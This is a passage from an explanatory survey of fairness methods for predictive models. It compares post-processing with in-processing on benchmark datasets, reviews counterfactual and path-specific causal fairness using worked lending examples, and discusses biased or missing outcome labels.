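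Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors had distorted earlier comparisons. One was comparing methods that left different gaps in error rates between groups. The usual software for post-processing closes the gap completely, while most competing methods only narrow it, so a competitor with a 5-point gap can easily look more accurate than post-processing with none. Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the best group thresholds for any permitted gap, so they could compare methods at the same gap.

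Earlier studies had also compared methods built on different underlying models. If a new fairness method uses gradient boosting and is compared with a post-processed logistic regression, it may score higher only because gradient boosting predicts better.

Unprocessing removes this advantage. It takes a model trained for fairness, keeps its scores, and chooses new group thresholds for accuracy alone. The result shows how accurate the model could have been without a fairness requirement. In the loan example, unprocessing the reweighed model for profit would set thresholds of about 0.5 for group A and 0.7 for group B. Because reweighing moved the scores without adding information about who repays, the lender would then approve the original 700 and 300 people and earn 1,000 again.

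The main tests used five tasks from folktables, a collection of datasets based on the American Community Survey, with race as the protected attribute. Cruz and Hardt combined four kinds of ordinary model with five fairness methods, including reductions and FairGBM. They tried 50 random settings for each of the 20 combinations, which gave 1,000 models per task. After unprocessing all 1,000, they picked the most accurate without considering fairness. They then post-processed that model for each permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point, and compared it with the other models on new records.

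On all five tasks, the post-processed model matched or beat every other model at every gap size, within the margin of error. Further tests with only two racial groups, and on a survey of health care use, gave the same result.

In three of the five tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. This finding is consistent with the main result, because the comparison applied new thresholds to that model's scores, but it suggests that some fairness methods help by improving the predictions themselves. One possible reason is extra computing, since reductions took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

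The finding also agrees with theory. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are nearly optimal, post-processing them gives a nearly optimal fair rule. Others have built counterexamples for other ways of measuring error, but Cruz and Hardt found no sign of them in their data. They suggest that gradient boosting produces nearly optimal scores on tabular data of this kind.

The study covers only one fairness measure, includes no images or text, and measures accuracy rather than profit. Its best-performing method needs the attribute at decision time, so it won't work for lenders that can't use the attribute then. Among the tested methods that use the attribute only in training, reductions and FairGBM did best.

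For tabular data and equalized odds, Cruz and Hardt's results are strong evidence against the older view that in-processing typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents that view, on the grounds that in-processing pursues both goals at the same time.

### Why newer benchmarks give other rankings

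The largest recent comparison, *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025), found that no method was best overall. It tested seven methods and an ordinary model on 44 datasets. Different choices of protected attribute gave 136 scenarios, and training all eight on five random splits of each scenario produced 5,440 models. Learned fair representations (which rewrites the records to hide group membership), grid search and adversarial training tended to rank well, but the rankings varied greatly between scenarios. Many of the methods' effects were no larger than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

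These results differ from Cruz and Hardt's largely because the two studies were designed to answer different questions. Simson and colleagues ran each method once per split and applied pre-processing and post-processing only to logistic regression. This is close to what happens when someone downloads a method and tries it on a new dataset. Cruz and Hardt searched for each method's best settings and compared results at equal gaps between groups.

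A method can rank well on fairness alone by making very poor predictions for everyone. In Cruz and Hardt's tests, learned fair representations reached small gaps between groups, but with a large loss of accuracy.

Simson and colleagues also looked for features of a dataset that predict how well a method will work. One that mattered for all seven methods was how easily a model could guess the protected attribute from the other columns. This is unsurprising for training-only methods, which have to work through proxies if the attribute isn't an input.

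Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, report an advantage for their own method, which rebalances the training records before each round of boosting. These are their results for Adult, averaged over ten splits:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 85.4% | 18.5 points |
| Reweighing | 85.3% | 11.5 points |
| Their method, mild setting | 81.1% | 4.3 points |
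| Their method, strict setting | 80.4% | 2.9 points |
| Reductions | 76.1% | 0 points |

Their method does produce results between those of reweighing and reductions, but the comparison leaves out group thresholds, which Cruz and Hardt would expect to perform best. Reweighing also looks good here because it removed more than a third of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy.

Rankings also change with the kind of data. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on synthetic records, which imitate real ones while protecting privacy. Pre-processing and post-processing corrected more of the disparity than in-processing, and grid search gave no reliable improvement. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tested images, which Cruz and Hardt did not, and found that a well-tuned ordinary model could match or beat the specialized methods. Randomly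 altering the training images, a standard technique for improving accuracy, made models fairer and more accurate on several datasets.

Another approach avoids the trade-off by not requiring equality between groups. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a system in which outsiders submit a group for which a model predicts badly, together with a better model for that group. If the submitted model also does better on new records, the system uses it for that group from then on. Each accepted change lowers both the group's error and the overall error, and later changes can undo very little of this improvement. Error rates may remain unequal, but the method doesn't make one group's predictions worse to match another's. It can't help when the data contain too few people from a group or lack the facts that would predict their outcomes.

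### German Credit, COMPAS and Adult

Many of these comparisons use the same three datasets, all of which have serious defects. German Credit has 1,000 loan records from 1973 to 1975, 700 of them good risks. Cruz and Hardt avoid it because it is old and small, and because coding errors documented by Grömping make it impossible to recover each borrower's sex. Studies still use sex as its protected attribute.

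The small size alone makes most fairness results on German Credit unreliable. A typical test split has 200 records, of which about 140 are good borrowers. Suppose 100 of these are men and 40 are women, and a model approves 90 of the men and 34 of the women. The true positive rates are 90% and 85%, a gap of 5 points. The standard error of that gap is

√(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.85 × 0.15/40) = 0.064,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from −7.5 to 17.5 points. The model could be much harder on women than it appears, or it could favour them.

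Averaging over several splits doesn't fully solve the problem, because studies usually report the size of the gap without its direction. If the model's true rate were 90% for both men and women, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 4.5 points. The average gaps that Asiaee and Aryan report on German Credit are therefore hard to distinguish from chance: 5.7 points for reweighing, and 4.6 and 6.3 points for two versions of their own method.

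COMPAS is larger, but studies use different versions of it. Agarwal and colleagues used 7,918 records, Narla used 6,172, and Asiaee and Aryan used 5,278. Cruz and Hardt leave COMPAS out, citing work by Bao and colleagues, among others, that found biased measurements and label leakage (an input that contains part of the answer).

ProPublica's two-year COMPAS file, which kept too many re-arrested people because of a processing error, is still in use. Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025) list a COMPAS file of 7,214 people in *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, and 45% of them were re-arrested, which matches the uncorrected rate. Predicting that nobody will be re-arrested is right 55% of the time in that file, but it would be right 64% of the time at the corrected rate of 36.2%. A model with 67% accuracy therefore beats this simple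 prediction by 12 percentage points at the uncorrected rate, but by only 3 at the corrected one.

Adult has 48,842 records, but some of its groups are small. In Zhang and colleagues' test data, only 11% of women earned more than $50,000, compared with 30% of men. There were only 590 high-earning women, so the margin of error on the gap in false negative rates was about plus or minus 4.4 percentage points. Simson and colleagues also repeat a criticism of several of these datasets, that the prediction task is contrived. In Adult's case, no institution makes decisions by predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000.

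Ding and colleagues created folktables in 2021 to replace Adult. Its income task has about 1.6 million records from 2018, which would shrink that margin of error to about 0.8 points if the mix of people were the same. Other tasks cover employment, health insurance, moving house and commuting time. The new dataset is large and recent enough to fix those problems with Adult, but its tasks are still not decisions that anyone has to make. Leakage is possible here too. Narla had to remove a column giving family income relative to the poverty line because it contained the income the model was supposed to predict.

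### What a sound comparison reports

A comparison should show each method's whole trade-off curve, start from equally good scores, and state which methods use the attribute at decision time. It should also include a baseline model that gives everyone the same prediction. In Asiaee and Aryan's tests, reductions had a gap of exactly zero and an accuracy of 76.1% on Adult and 70.0% on German Credit. A model that always predicts the more common outcome gets the same accuracies, so the reductions models were evidently giving everyone the same prediction. Without the baseline, a reader could mistake this result for perfect fairness with a moderate loss of accuracy.

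Group sizes matter as much as the total number of records. Narla tested one post-processing tool on eight benchmarks. On COMPAS, with logistic regression, the tool reduced the largest gap in predicted re-arrest between racial groups from 38.5 to 18.7 points among groups with at least 30 people. With all groups included, the gap rose from 54.5 to 71.4 points. The measure compares the highest group rate with the lowest, so very small groups can distort it, and the test data contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant.

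The choice of records used to set the thresholds can also reverse a result. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, often fits its training records almost perfectly, so thresholds chosen on those records work badly for new people. On a health survey, the tool widened the gap for Narla's random forest from 8.9 points to 25.3 when it used training records, but narrowed it from 8.6 points to 3.7 when it used records the model had not seen.

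Before these two checks, post-processing had reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 points. Each of the five failures disappeared under one check or the other. Post-processing also widened the gap in three of the four cases where it started below 5 points, and those failures remained under both checks.

A comparison isolates the effect of a fairness requirement only if nothing else changes. On data about law graduates, Narla's tool cut the racial gap in predicted bar passage by 96% to 97% for three kinds of model, but accuracy fell by 15.9 points for one and only 1.0 point for another. Part of that loss comes from how the tool set its thresholds. The original models used the standard cutoff, while the tool chose thresholds to maximize the average of two accuracy rates, one among people who pass and one among people who fail. When most people pass, that goal lowers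 ordinary accuracy even with no fairness requirement.

Finally, a comparison should report the rates in each group, not only the gap or ratio between them. On a set of consumer loans, the tool reduced the ratio of predicted default rates between the poorest and richest borrowers from 2.8 to almost exactly 1. It did so by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, twice the share who defaulted.

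## Causal and counterfactual fairness

The methods compared so far equalize a rate between groups. They correct a gap in approval rates the same way whether one group earns less because employers underpay it or because its members are younger on average. Causal definitions of fairness take the reason for the gap into account. They require a model of how the protected attribute affects the other facts about a person, and they compare a prediction with what it would have been if the attribute had been different.

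### Causal graphs and structural equations

Take a lender that knows each applicant's income, and let A = 1 for a disadvantaged group and A = 0 for everyone else. Suppose that annual income, in thousands, is

income = 40 − 10A + U.

The background variable U stands for everything else that affects income, such as skill and luck. It has the same distribution in both groups, with an average of zero, so average income is 40 when A = 0 and 30 when A = 1.

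This is a structural equation, so it works in only one direction. Changing a person's group would change their income, but a pay rise would not change their group. A causal graph shows the same information as arrows, here one from A to income and one from U to income. A structural causal model has one such equation for each variable it explains, plus a distribution for the background variables. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed this framework, and most work on causal fairness uses it.

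The lender can use the equation to answer a counterfactual question in three steps. Suppose an applicant has A = 1 and an income of 35.

1. Infer the background variable from the record: U = 35 − 40 + 10 = 5.
2. Set A to 0 and leave U alone.
3. Recalculate the income: 40 + 5 = 45.

If the model is right, this applicant would have earned 45 in the other group.

### Predicting from the background variables

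Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor fair if each person's prediction would have been the same had their protected attribute been different. With X for the rest of the record and Ŷ for the prediction, the condition is

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. The subscript A←a′ means that the model sets A to a′. Both sides describe the same people, those who actually belong to group a and have the record x.

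*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) both misleadingly describe this test as changing the attribute while all other attributes stay the same. Any blind model would pass that version, including one that used income alone. In Kusner and colleagues' definition, only what the attribute doesn't affect stays fixed. Changing A raises the applicant's income from 35 to 45, so a model based on income alone fails.

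A predictor is certain to pass if it uses only variables that the attribute doesn't affect. A lender's records may contain no such variables, so Kusner and colleagues' procedure is to infer the background variables and predict from those. In the example, the predictor uses

U = income − 40 + 10A.

An income of 35 gives U = 5 if A = 1 and U = −5 if A = 0. An applicant with A = 0 would need an income of 45 to get U = 5. The lender therefore can't score an applicant without knowing their group. This makes the method very different from a blind model, although both aim to stop the attribute from affecting the result.

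Kusner and colleagues give an example where adding race makes a prediction both fairer and more accurate. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that knows only the colour of the car will overcharge this group. An ordinary linear regression on both colour and race adjusts for the group's preference and is counterfactually fair.

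Fairness costs the insurer nothing because race has no effect on accidents. It does have a cost when the attribute affects the outcome. Suppose the two groups of loan applicants are the same size and, for incomes up to 50, an applicant's chance of repaying is income divided by 50. The most accurate prediction from U alone is (35 + U)/50. Here are the results for two applicants with U = 5:

| Applicant | Income | Actual chance of repaying | Fair prediction |
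|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 35 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| A = 0 | 45 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The fair score is 10 percentage points too high for everyone in the disadvantaged group and 10 too low for everyone else, so it isn't calibrated within groups. A lender with the earlier threshold of 0.6 would approve everyone with U of at least −5. These applicants have incomes of at least 25 in the disadvantaged group and at least 35 in the other, which correspond to actual repayment chances of at least 0.5 and 0.7. In this example, counterfactual fairness therefore amounts to separate group thresholds, the same ones that maximize profit under demographic parity.

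Kusner and colleagues deliberately accept this kind of inaccuracy. If prejudiced employers lower a group's income and this leads to more defaults, a lender that predicts defaults accurately lets the effects of that prejudice into its lending decisions. They argue that actual default is then the wrong basis for the decision. On this view, the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity hardly matters, because both measures are defined using actual outcomes.

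Applicants who get loans because of a counterfactually fair prediction can still default. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 paper, asks whether such loans help them. He imagines a business owner whose community is prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. The prejudice makes the business more likely to fail, whatever the lender predicts, and the owner may be left with the debt. Silva suggests screening out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction and ranking the remaining applicants by the fair one. He also suggests that governments or charities share the cost of failure, for instance through tax incentives for banks.

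### The law school test

Kusner and colleagues tested their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from earlier grades, law school entrance exam (LSAT) scores, race and sex. They judged that race and sex affected all the academic records, so their method could not use any of those records directly as predictors.

They tried two ways of inferring one. The first assumes that a student's knowledge, which isn't observed, affects all the grades and scores, and estimates its likely values for each student. The second predicts earlier grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, then uses only the residuals, the part of each grade or score that race and sex don't predict. The income example works like the second method.

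| Model | Typical error (root mean squared error) |
|---|---|
| All variables | 0.873 |
| Without race and sex | 0.894 |
| Fair, from residuals | 0.918 |
| Fair, from inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The two fair models had errors 5% and 6% larger than the model with all variables. Kusner and colleagues also tested how predictions changed when they altered race or sex in simulated data. Changing race shifted the predictions of both ordinary models, but changing sex made almost no difference, because in their causal model sex had little effect on grades or scores. The simulated data came from the knowledge model, so this test can't show whether that model is right.

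### Which routes are allowed

Counterfactual fairness blocks every effect of the attribute. Nabi and Shpitser, Chiappa and others have developed path-specific fairness, which blocks only some paths through the causal graph.

Suppose 7 of the income gap of 10 arises because members of the disadvantaged group work in lower-paid occupations, and 3 because employers pay them less for the same job. If an applicant from this group earns 35, a lender that accepts both effects leaves that figure unchanged. A lender that accepts the effect of occupation but not unequal pay adds 3 and treats the income as 38. A lender that accepts neither adds 10 and treats it as 45.

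*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives a college admissions example in which race affects educational opportunities, which in turn affect applicants' preparation and how much coaching they get for the entrance test. A college might allow race to affect admissions through preparation but not through coaching. To apply that rule, it must estimate what each applicant's test score would have been with different coaching and the same preparation.

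The data can't show which routes are acceptable, so a lender, regulator or court has to decide. Someone also has to choose the protected attributes. Kusner and colleagues point out that a mother's race affects her child's race but not the other way round. A rule could therefore use the mother's race and still pass the test, unless her race is also protected.

Plečko and Bareinboim divide the association between an attribute and a prediction into direct effects, indirect effects through other variables, and associations that come from shared causes. They call the variables on permitted routes business necessities. They also require the prediction to respond to a change along a permitted route as strongly as the outcome does.

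### Blocking direct effects in COMPAS

In *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to the black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. Following Plečko and Bareinboim's causal graph, they blocked the direct effects of race, sex and age on predicted re-arrest but allowed any effect that passed through the number of prior offences or the seriousness of the charge.

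They first trained an ordinary neural network on all five variables, then trained it further with two penalties. One applies if changing only race, sex or age changes the prediction. The other applies if the network's response to prior offences or the charge moves away from the original network's.

The second penalty counters a model's tendency to replace a blocked variable with correlated ones. In one of their simulations, the protected attribute had a true effect of −1 and two permitted variables had effects of 1 each. Blocking only the attribute reduced the estimated effects of the permitted variables to about 0.5.

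| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Remaining direct effects | Change in permitted effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 69% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |
| First penalty only | 64% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Both penalties | 66% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The last two columns measure effects on the network's internal score, so only their relative sizes matter. With both penalties, the network lost 3 percentage points of accuracy. About 47% of these defendants were re-arrested, so predicting no re-arrest for anyone would be right 53% of the time. The penalized network therefore kept 13 of the 16 points that the unpenalized one gained over this rule. The 47% re-arrest rate matches the rate in ProPublica's uncorrected file.

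Edström and colleagues blocked race, sex and age together, so their results don't show how much accuracy would be lost by ignoring race alone. Age is a strong predictor of re-arrest and may account for much of the loss. The researchers also don't report error rates by race. Black defendants with more prior offences would still get higher scores, because the study didn't block the effect of race through prior offences.

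They also proved that a predictor can meet both conditions exactly only if the attribute and the permitted variable don't interact. Suppose each prior offence raises the risk of re-arrest by 5 points for a 20-year-old and by 2 points for a 50-year-old. A predictor that ignores age must add the same number of points per offence for both, so it will get the effect of prior offences wrong for at least one of them.

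### Moving the data to a fairer world

In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) change the data instead of the model. They use two existing methods to approximate records from a "fictitious and normatively desired" world, in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. Both methods use ranks. For example, if a black applicant's debt ratio is higher than that of 30% of black applicants, the methods replace it with the ratio that is higher than that of 30% of white applicants.

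The data are 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of black applicants. The table compares models trained and tested on the original records with models trained and tested on the altered ones.

| Records | AUC | Gap in approval rates | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in positive predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.716 | 19.1 points | 16.0 points | 10.9 points |
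| Altered, first method | 0.712 | 1.1 points | 0.9 points | 1.0 points |
| Altered, second method | 0.713 | 0.6 points | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |

Leininger and colleagues conclude that such methods can overcome both the trade-off with accuracy and the conflict between fairness measures. They can overcome the conflict because the altered world is designed to have equal base rates, which is one of the exceptions in the impossibility theorems.

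The AUCs don't show that a lender can make fair predictions without losing accuracy, because each model is tested on the same kind of records, original or altered, that it was trained on. In the income example, altering the records would add 10 to every disadvantaged applicant's income and 20 percentage points to their chance of repaying. A model trained on these records would give an applicant who earns 35 a 90% chance of repaying. This would match the altered test records, but only 70% of such applicants would actually repay. The Wisconsin records contain no repayments, so even the first AUC measures only how well a model reproduces past approvals.

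Leininger and colleagues reply that accuracy on the original records is a poor standard if those records reflect discrimination. They treat all of race's effects on approval as unjust, although their framework can allow exceptions. They also note that an incorrect causal graph can leave some of these effects in place.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

In the income example, the counterfactually fair rule also gave equal approval rates. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactually fair rules generally do this.

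One half of their argument is that the background variables have the same distribution in every group, so predictions made from them alone do too, which is demographic parity. Silva agrees that this holds when the predictor uses only background variables unrelated to the attribute, but points out that it doesn't hold in general for path-specific fairness. In the COMPAS network described above, for example, groups with different numbers of prior offences get different scores.

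The other half is more controversial. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and declare its output to be the background variable. A new predictor that repeats this variable is then counterfactually fair, because changing the attribute doesn't change the variable. Silva objects that calling the output a background variable doesn't make it a fact about the person that would have stayed the same had they belonged to another group.

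To put his counterexample in terms of income, suppose a lender scores people by how far their income is above or below their group's average, and that incomes are equally spread out in both groups. An applicant with A = 1 and an income of 35 scores 5. Scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the rule satisfies demographic parity. It is counterfactually fair only if this applicant would also have been 5 above average in the other group.

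Let ρ be the correlation between the income people would have in one group and the income they would have in the other. The structural equation assumes that ρ is 1, so the applicant would have earned exactly 45. If incomes follow a normal distribution and ρ is 0.5, the best guess is 42.5. The actual figure could be well above or below that, and the score would usually change. Nobody can observe the same person's income in both groups, so neither records nor experiments can determine ρ.

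Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge a similar result by Nilforoshan and colleagues, who showed that demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem applies when the analyst is free to choose the model. A lender with that freedom could claim counterfactual fairness for any rule with equal approval rates, which is a good reason to distrust the claim if the lender has no independent evidence for its causal model.

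They also compared the methods on the law school data. One alternative rescaled each student's predicted grade using the average and spread in the student's group, and the other converted it to a rank within the group.

| Method | Error | Consistent with demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.881 | No |
| Without race and sex | 0.933 | No |
| Fair, from residuals | 0.908 | No |
| Fair, from inferred knowledge | 0.936 | Yes |
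| Rescaling within groups | 0.919 | Yes |
| Ranking within groups | 0.921 | Yes |

The simple methods beat the inferred-knowledge model and keep students from the same group in their original order. The residuals failed the parity test because they still differed between groups, so a model that is fair in theory may not be fair on real data. The comparison has problems, though. The model without race and sex had a larger error here than in Kusner and colleagues' test (0.933 against 0.894). Rosenblatt and Witter also used this model to represent the simplest version of counterfactual fairness. Silva objects that the model is the opposite of that version, which excludes every variable that race or sex affects.

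### Rules that nobody would prefer

Nilforoshan and colleagues object instead that causally fair rules can be worse for everyone. They study two families of definitions. One restricts the effect of the attribute on decisions, as counterfactual and path-specific fairness do. The other compares people by what would happen after a decision. For example, counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates across groups, both among applicants who would graduate if admitted and among those who would not.

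Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated a college with 100,000 applicants and a limited number of places. Applicants from one racial group had fewer educational opportunities on average, and so were less well prepared and had lower test scores. The college could see only race and test scores, and it valued both graduation and diversity. For each definition of fairness, they calculated the best admissions rule that satisfied it. In every case, the fair rule was Pareto dominated: another rule produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group.

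They then proved that, for almost every population, any rule that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, counterfactual fairness or path-specific fairness is dominated in this way. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The people judging the rule agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all, and on how to rank applicants from the same group. They may disagree about how much diversity matters.
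- No large block of applicants has exactly the same value to the college.
- The college can admit only a fixed share of applicants.

"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. Exceptions exist, but they are as rare as two groups with exactly equal base rates.

In the simulation, the only rule that satisfied counterfactual fairness was to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of test score or race.

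The income example shows why. Suppose that belonging to the disadvantaged group costs some people 5 and others 15, and the lender can't tell who lost which amount. Suppose also that no one has a better chance of approval than advantaged applicants who earn 50. In the disadvantaged group, these applicants would have earned 45 or 35, so fairness requires their chance to equal an average of the chances of disadvantaged applicants at those two incomes. An average can equal the highest chance only if both parts do, so disadvantaged applicants at both incomes must have the highest chance too. But those who earn 35 would have earned 40 or 50 in the advantaged group, so advantaged applicants who earn 40 must also have the highest chance. The argument continues in steps of 10 until an advantaged applicant who earns 20 has the same chance as one who earns 60.

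The original example avoids this result because everyone in the disadvantaged group lost exactly 10. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention this exception but doubt it is common, since race probably affects different people's test scores by different amounts. If so, a rule that relies on ordinary records can rarely be exactly counterfactually fair.

One possible reply is that counterfactual fairness applies to predictions, not final decisions, a distinction Silva drew in answer to other critics. A college could make counterfactually fair predictions of first-year grades, then choose its class with diversity and other goals in mind. This avoids part of the objection, because Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem is about decisions. But the final decisions may then depend on race in ways the definition was meant to prevent.

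The theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss or cover rules that are only approximately fair. It doesn't address the view that letting race affect a decision through a forbidden route is wrong in itself, and worth preventing even if that means fewer graduates and less diversity. Nilforoshan and colleagues would build the college's goals directly into its utility. They say this still requires causal reasoning, because the college has to estimate the effects of its decisions.

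### Can race be a cause?

All these methods assume that it makes sense to ask what would have happened to the same person with a different race or sex. The statistician Paul Holland expressed an early doubt in the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Researchers can't assign people to a race the way they can assign them to take a drug.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that facing certain expectations and treatment is part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, not an effect of a separate trait. A causal graph with an arrow from sex to that treatment therefore wrongly shows part of the category as one of its effects. The authors would instead diagram what makes up a social category and use the diagrams to debate which treatment is wrong.

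In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) also doubt that every social category allows such counterfactuals. Someone has to choose which imagined world to compare with the real one, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a lender asks what a black applicant would have earned if she had been white. If her parents, neighbourhood and school all change with her race, it is hard to say in what sense she is the same person. If they all stay the same, the comparison leaves out much of what race has done to her income. With the earlier numbers, changing them might add 10 to her income, while keeping them the same might add almost nothing.

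Kusner and colleagues answer that "race" in a causal model is shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Researchers have tested one such change by randomly varying the names on job applications. Nilforoshan and colleagues likewise suggest that a study can sometimes avoid the difficulty by studying perceived race. Silva adds that race can be a complex concept and still have aspects that act as causes.

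The concept of perceived race works well when a loan officer or prosecutor reads a file, but not when a score is based on income. Changing the name on the application would leave the applicant's income at 35, because the gap built up over years of schooling and work. Treating race as a bundle is more useful here, because a lender can ask what an applicant would earn if employers paid both groups equally for the same job, a change someone could make. The lender would then add 3 to the applicant's income without imagining her as a member of another race. This doesn't fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, since someone still has to argue that unequal pay is the kind of treatment a lender should correct for.

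### An unmeasured common cause

Even if race can be a cause, the gap between two groups may not all be its effect. Suppose that some families come from a low-wage region, and that this affects both which group a person belongs to and how much they earn. Let R = 1 for people from such families, who make up 75% of the disadvantaged group and 25% of the other. With V for the remaining background factors, suppose that income is

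income = 43 − 4A − 12R + V.

The group averages are still 30 and 40. But an applicant with A = 1 and an income of 35 would now have earned 39, not 45, in the other group, because changing the applicant's group wouldn't change where the family came from.

A lender that doesn't record family origin might still use the old formula, income − 40 + 10A, which gives the applicant a score of 5. Had the applicant belonged to the other group, the score would have been 39 − 40 = −1. The formula was counterfactually fair under the first model but is unfair under this one, because it adds 10 for a disadvantage that lowered income by only 4.

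Even with data on regions, the lender might not know how much to add. If discrimination had pushed the disadvantaged group into the low-wage region, group membership would lower income partly through region. The average effect would then be 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10, and adding 10 would be right on average. The same records fit both histories, so the lender needs outside evidence about whether group membership or region came first.

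Rosenblatt and Witter cite work by Kilbertus and colleagues on how sensitive counterfactual fairness is to unmeasured common causes of this kind. Kusner and colleagues warn that no data can fully confirm a set of structural equations, because infinitely many sets fit the same observations. When several causal models are plausible, they have proposed looking for a predictor that is approximately fair under all of them. In this example, the lender could add 7 to the disadvantaged group's scores. Changing an applicant's group would then raise the score by 3 under one model and lower it by 3 under the other.

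## Faulty and missing outcome records

A model's measured accuracy is the share of its predictions that match the recorded outcomes. But those records can be wrong or missing, or they can measure something other than what the lender or court cares about. If these faults affect one group more than another, they distort both the accuracy and the fairness figures. A fairness requirement may therefore make predictions more accurate even when it lowers measured accuracy.

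### Arrest as a stand-in for reoffending

Developers train and test recidivism tools on new arrests because nobody has a complete record of new crimes. Arrest rates depend on policing as well as behaviour, since the police have to learn of an offence and catch someone for it, and they also arrest some innocent people.

Suppose 40% of released people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, and the police arrest 75% of the reoffenders in the first and 50% in the second. The re-arrest rates are then 30% and 20%. A model that gives everyone in the first neighbourhood a score of 30% and everyone in the second a score of 20% is perfectly calibrated against the records, although people in the two neighbourhoods are equally risky. The measured error rates are also wrong, because 14% of the people with no new arrest in the first neighbourhood and 25% in the second did reoffend, and any of them a model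 flags will count as false positives.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, point out that the COMPAS data come from one Florida county with its own pattern of policing, and that using re-arrest to measure reoffending assumes the police catch every offender. They don't estimate how much this matters. ProPublica's uncorrected re-arrest rates, 51.4% for black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants, give a rough idea. If wrongful arrests are rare, the two groups could have reoffended equally often only if the police caught black reoffenders 1.3 times as often as white ones, and arrest data alone can't show whether they did.

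Records can also influence later policing. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) describes work by Ensign and colleagues on this feedback, in which police watch high-crime neighbourhoods more closely and therefore record still more crime there.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, and a court sees how a defendant behaves on release only if it releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is a recorded outcome.

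In the loan example, the lender with a threshold of 0.6 has outcomes for 700 people in group A and 300 in group B. The repayment rates among these borrowers are 81.4% and 76.7%, a gap of less than 5 points, although the gap among all applicants is 20 points. The lender can't calculate a true positive rate.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes the usual ways to handle missing outcomes. The simplest is to train and test only on approved applicants. The alternative, reject inference, estimates what refused applicants would have done. A lender can fit a model to approved applicants and use it to fill in the missing outcomes, or give extra weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones. With weights, an approved applicant who had a 5% chance of approval counts 20 times. *Don't Throw it Away!*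 (2022) warns that such small probabilities can make the results very unstable.

Reject inference needs every kind of applicant to have had some chance of approval, which a strict cutoff rules out. It also assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same file are equally likely to repay. This assumption fails when the decision maker used information that helps predict repayment but isn't in the file. The same problem occurs in court. If a judge releases defendants whose families come to court, and those defendants reoffend less, a model trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk of those who were detained.

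Approving some people at random would remove the need for this second assumption. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that this raises ethical concerns in some settings, such as deciding bail by a coin flip.

### Searching among equally accurate models

Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. Coston and colleagues used this to look for fairer models. Given a limit on how much predictive performance the institution will give up, their method finds the model with the smallest disparity. Lawyers would call such a model a less discriminatory alternative.

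Coston and colleagues tested their method on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. The bank funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The study compared applicants from disadvantaged regions with all other applicants, not racial groups. To get outcomes for every applicant, the researchers estimated each person's chances of funding and default, then used those estimates to simulate both.

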